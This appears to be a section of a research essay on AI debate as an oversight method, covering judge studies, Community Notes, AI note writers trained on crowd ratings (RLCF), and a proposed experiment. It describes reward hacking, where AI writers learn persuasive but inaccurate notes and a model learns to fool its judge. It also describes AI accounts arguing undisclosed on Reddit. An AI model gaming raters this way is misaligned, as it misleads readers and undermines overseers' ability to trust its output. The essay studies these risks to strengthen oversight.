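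Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 4.7 points for sceptical judges, which is not statistically significant. It was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. The abstract can give the impression that the 15.2 and 4.7 points are improvements from debate alone.

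*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects from science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In one condition, the final question was about a related subtopic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000.

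| | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same subtopic | 41.3% | 57.61% | .028 |
| Debate, related subtopic | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |

The first row shows a clear improvement, but the group started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. The consultancy figures fit 39 correct answers out of 80 at the end. The final debate score is about 9 points higher, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +24, so the final scores alone don't show that debate worked better than consultancy. Another group of judges, who read debates before discussing them with one another, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain is in the same direction as the first group's, but it was not significant after correction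 for the number of tests.

The data don't establish that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, because the rise on those subtopics was not significant. Carro and colleagues say it does carry over, because final accuracy was almost the same in both debate conditions, but that comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than 10 points in either direction.

Combining several people's verdicts on a debate may improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further.

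Results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title implies. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to gain. Panels of seven copies of one model did no better than panels of three, as expected if copies share their errors.

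In the two studies, human judges were more accurate after reading both sides than before, and in the COVID-19 study they were better protected against a misleading AI than people who heard only one side. They were still wrong about 30% of the time in that study and 42% in the other, so their verdicts would be a noisy reward for training.

Neither study included judges who read a neutral summary of the same evidence, so some of the benefit may come from seeing both sides, and one AI that presented them fairly might do as well as two that compete. The debaters were also ordinary models not trained against human judges. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues learned through practice that their judge favored long answers, and debaters rewarded for persuading people could discover human weaknesses in the same way.

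## How far a platform resembles a supervised debate

On r/ChangeMyView and Community Notes, AI systems have made arguments to people who decided whether they succeeded. A supervised debate also works this way, but each platform lacks several other parts of the full procedure. The entries below are judgments about how each system works, not measurements.

| Feature | Debate in training | Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView | Community Notes | Habermolt |
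|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent of equal skill | Usually a copy of the same model | None assigned | Other writers, who seldom defend the post | Other users' agents |
| Opposed incentives | One side's gain is the other's loss | No, several commenters can win deltas | Partly, since notes compete for raters | No, the aim is a shared statement |
| Judge knows an AI is arguing | Yes | No | Yes, from a label | The judges are agents too |
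| Fixed question | Yes | The poster's view, or any part of it | Whether a note helps readers of one post | Yes |
| Check against truth | In experiments with known answers | None | None | None, and many questions have no true answer |
| Verdict used in training | Yes | Only past deltas, for one of three versions | Yes, for the Community Writer | None reported |

Forecasting tournaments have the check against truth that these three platforms lack, but forecasters submit numbers, and nobody has to argue.

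### A lone commenter works like a consultant

The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView was closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody was assigned to argue against the AI accounts. Other members could defend the poster's view further down the thread, but they didn't know they were arguing against an AI.

Direct replies have to challenge the poster's view, so their closest match in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues is the consultancy sessions in which the AI disagreed with the judge's first answer.

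| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

If every judge who switched had awarded a delta, the consultants would have earned about 62 deltas for correcting a mistake and 71 for causing one, with nothing in the deltas to distinguish the two. The proportions would differ on Reddit, because in the experiment the researchers chose the consultant's side at random and most judges started with the right answer.

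Consultancy also left judges too sure of themselves. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between their stated confidence and whether they were right, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25.

### Community Notes has a contest but little defence

Community Notes has more of the features of a debate. Raters know when an AI wrote a note, judge the note against a particular post, and can often compare it with other notes. The main missing feature is an AI that defends the post.

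R Street reported that AI writers can't classify a post as "not misleading". X's developer guide lists that option, but at least part of the guide is out of date, because it still limits AI writers to test notes. Either way, the writers with published designs write nothing when they find no fault with a post. Li and Bakker's writer skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. In a debate, an AI that thought a post was accurate would have to argue that to the judge, but raters on X never learn that the AI reached this conclusion.

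AI writers don't necessarily answer one another either. Li and Bakker's AI writer wrote each note without looking at the others on the post. Raters may still use what they learn from one note to judge the next. The researchers treat this as a complication because they don't know the order in which people read the notes. But it could help oversight, because someone who has read the correct date of a video in one note can spot the wrong date in another.

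Much of the opposition to AI notes consists of ticking a box that says a note isn't needed. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) assumes that if even one person says this about a post, the post is probably an opinion and not a false claim. A ticked box may be a useful signal for researchers, but it gives other raters no argument or source to consider.

Collaborative notes come closer to an exchange, because people criticise an AI's draft and the AI revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, revisions that took up a challenge to a main claim were associated with a gain of about 0.085 in the helpfulness score, and a note needs a score of 0.40 to become visible. The estimate comes from only 285 revisions, and the score measures approval, not accuracy. The AI also decides which objections to accept, whereas in a debate the judge would decide.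 It adopted 37.7% of criticisms of its sources.

Habermolt combines the roles of debater and judge more fully, since each agent both writes and ranks statements. Users could act as independent judges, but few check what their agents do.

### Training AI writers on crowd ratings

The closest link between these platforms and debate training is the use of crowd ratings to improve AI writers. When X opened note writing to AI in July 2025, it said feedback from raters could make AI agents more accurate and less biased, and called this "a powerful feedback loop" (The Week, 2025).

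Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a method for doing this, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X. Ordinary training from human feedback often uses a small group of people who choose the better of two answers. RLCF would instead use ratings from the whole community:

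1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a note.
2. The AI writer drafts a new note, and the reward model predicts its ratings from each type of user.
3. The software combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, the number that the bridging algorithm uses to decide whether X shows a note.
4. Training uses the expected intercept as the reward, so the writer becomes more likely to produce notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

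Suppose 80% of raters lean left, 20% lean right, and the overall mean rating is 0.3. As in the earlier bridging algorithm example, the intercept is the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings, minus the overall mean.

| Draft | Left camp | Right camp | Average of all raters | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but sarcastic | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| B: accurate and neutral | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.425 |
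| C: polished, with a false detail that few people check | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.475 |

A reward based on average approval would rank A above B. RLCF ranks B above A, as its designers intend, but it ranks C above both. RLCF's reward corrects for partisan appeal but does not separately measure accuracy.

(*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses the same name for a different method, in which citations provide the feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) therefore also trains a model on a community's preferences.)

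#### What X has trained

X's parent company has since implemented part of this idea in the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues don't explain how they trained its custom version of Grok on Community Notes data, and they don't mention reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how closely they followed the proposal.

The writer's helpfulness filter is another Grok model trained on the same kind of data. It works much like a reward model, but its predictions are used to discard finished drafts. Contributors' past verdicts therefore influence both what the AI writes and which drafts are kept. Even without further training, repeatedly choosing the draft with the highest predicted approval would shift the published notes toward what contributors have favored.

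X prohibits developers from using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, so the platform's owner is much better placed than outsiders to train writers on these verdicts.

### Learning to please raters

Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI writers learn to produce notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate. The maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how this can happen, because their model learned to fool its judge when it trained without a critic. Nothing in X's description of the Community Writer's training suggests that it included a critic. The comparison is loose, because the judge in the experiment was a small AI model, while people keep rating the Community Writer's new notes. Their ratings can expose notes that a prediction model overrated, but not mistakes that people also miss.

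The size of this risk depends on how well ratings track the truth. *Fact-check?* found visible notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Individual ratings differed much less between the two groups. Raters marked notes as helpful 54.7% of the time on posts Grok judged inaccurate and 47.8% of the time on posts it judged accurate. Grok makes mistakes, and 37.4% of the visible notes on posts it judged accurate added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim. Still, ratings like these may be a weak signal of truth for a model to learn from.

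*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) checked health notes with an AI-based framework. The framework's results on correctness differed from the raters' for 14.0% of the notes that raters had found helpful. In 89 notes classified by the framework as relevant but incorrect, common problems were claims that the cited source didn't support, distorted details and overstated conclusions. The paper concludes that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. Some of the differences may be due to the framework's own errors, and the 2024 study of COVID-19 notes found far fewer mistakes.

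Raters catch some plain mistakes. According to CJR, they rejected AI notes that described Donald Trump as a private citizen or treated his presidency as over during his second term. However, *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that as claims became harder to check, raters complained more often about missing key points but were no more likely to call the notes incorrect. A writer trained on such ratings might learn to avoid difficult claims and look for ones that are easy to rebut.

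SpaceXAI could test for helpfulness hacking with notes it already has. On a random 10% of posts, it allowed the Community Writer to submit a note from the standard Grok model alongside one from the version trained on Community Notes data. Experts could check both notes for accuracy without knowing which model wrote each. Higher approval but more factual errors from the trained version would be a warning sign of helpfulness hacking. The two versions also use different prompts, so training may not explain the whole difference.

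#### The proposed safeguards

Li and colleagues would let only people rate notes. This keeps the final decision with people, but does not make them better at spotting errors. They also suggest rewarding writers for trying new styles and lines of research, because a model that only maximised its predicted score would soon settle on bland, inoffensive notes. These rewards would make notes more varied, but not necessarily more accurate.

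The most relevant safeguard that Li and colleagues propose is a debate. One AI would look for misrepresented sources, counter-evidence and faulty logic in a note, a second would defend the note, and a human rater would decide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these AI assistants could make the same mistakes as the note writers. Miller and colleagues do not describe an AI that criticises a note in front of raters. Such a critic would add much of what Community Notes needs to resemble a debate.

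### Errors that both camps share

A bridging algorithm offers good protection against errors that only one political camp believes. Suppose each camp would approve a particular kind of false note 20% of the time. The chance that both approve it is

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

where *e* is 0.2 and ρ is the correlation between the two camps' errors. If the errors are independent, both camps approve 4% of these notes. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12%, and if the camps always make the same mistakes it is 20%, no better than asking one camp alone.

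Training could gradually weaken this protection. Errors that either camp notices lower a writer's reward, so training discourages them, and the errors that remain will tend to be those that both camps miss. This is an inference from how the reward works, and nobody has measured it on X.

Experiments with panels of AI judges also show that judges can agree and still be wrong. In examples from *JuryProbe* (2026), three AI judges all accepted false claims, such as a wrong release date for a film, but rejected them once they had a trusted reference. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families all gave the wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and attributes four of these cases to assumptions or habits that the models shared. People on the left and right may have less in common than these models do, but they can still make the same mistake if they read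 the same misleading headline.

Requiring agreement can also block accurate notes. *Two Fault Lines* found that raters disagree along a second dimension, which it interprets as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. It examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the left from the right. X published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral.

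X's algorithm places viewpoints on a single scale, so it records the divisive notes mainly as less helpful. Some of them may deserve their low scores. But if people who distrust a health agency mark down an accurate note that relies on its figures, a writer trained on those ratings learns to avoid such notes. Adding the second dimension to the model would show where the disagreement comes from, but not who is right.

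### Platforms as test beds for oversight

Oversight researchers could learn from platforms because they have real disputes and many judges. Li and Bakker collected 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters in three months, whereas Rahman and colleagues had 68 judges and 896 sessions. Paid participants may also give the answers they think researchers want. Contributors on X rate notes in their own time, and they bring the haste and political loyalty that a supervision method would have to handle. Indicator calls X "the world's largest live experiment in automated fact-checking", and Li and colleagues see the public data as a test bed for new training methods.

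But many of these ratings come from the same few people. *Two Fault Lines* found a Gini coefficient of 0.718 for how ratings are distributed among contributors, on a scale where 0 means everyone rates equally often and the value approaches 1 if one person does all the rating. Contributors also choose what to rate, whereas Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to get equal numbers with mainstream and sceptical views. Li and Bakker could not randomly assign posts to human and AI writers, because people on a live platform write about whatever they like.

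The lack of a correct answer is a more serious problem, because researchers can learn what wins approval but not whether approval goes to the side that is right, which is the question debate is meant to answer. Many notes also concern claims that a rater could check with a quick search. Success on these would be weak evidence that people can supervise an AI whose work they can't check themselves.

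Consent is another obstacle. The University of Washington's ethics board decided that the study of collaborative notes, which used public and anonymised data, was not human-subjects research. That reasoning would be hard to apply to an experiment that changes what contributors see. Raters can learn from an AI label who wrote a note, but not that they are taking part in a study.

Platforms are therefore already useful for studying how AI wins approval from a varied crowd. To test oversight, researchers would need to add correct answers, random assignment and consent.

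### An experiment with an opposing note

One experiment could add all three. Researchers would select posts containing a factual claim that is still in doubt but likely to be settled within weeks, such as how many people died in a flood or who wrote a leaked document. An AI would write a note disputing each post, and a program would randomly assign the post to one of three groups:

- **Single note:** raters see only the AI note that disputes the post.
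- **Neutral summary:** raters see the same note and an AI summary of the evidence on both sides.
- **Opposing note:** raters see the same note and a reply from a copy of the same AI, which defends the post.

All the AI texts would carry labels and appear at the same time. Once the facts were known, experts unaware of the groups would judge whether each original note was right. The main result would be how often raters approved a wrong note or rejected a right one.

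The researchers would not be knowingly spreading falsehoods, because nobody would know the answers in advance. Some notes would still be wrong, and screenshots can spread drafts, as happened with the false MSNBC note. Only contributors who agree to take part should therefore see the test notes, and the researchers should tell them the correct answers afterwards. X would have to build this into its rating page unless the researchers recruited contributors and ran a copy of the page elsewhere.

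If the opposing note reduced mistakes from 20% to 15%, the researchers would need about 900 posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Community Writer covers 2,700 posts in about two days, but far fewer would contain a suitable claim.

If people make fewer mistakes with an opposing note than with a neutral summary, that would be evidence that competition between AI systems helps people judge, and X would have a good reason to pair AI notes with opposing ones. If the summary works just as well, one AI that presents both sides fairly might be enough. If neither reduces mistakes, that would support those who doubt that crowd ratings can supervise AI writers.

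The researchers could also run the bridging algorithm on the ratings and count the wrong notes that passed, which would directly measure the errors that both camps share. But the results would apply best to claims that events soon confirm or refute, and people most need help supervising AI on questions where events provide no such check.
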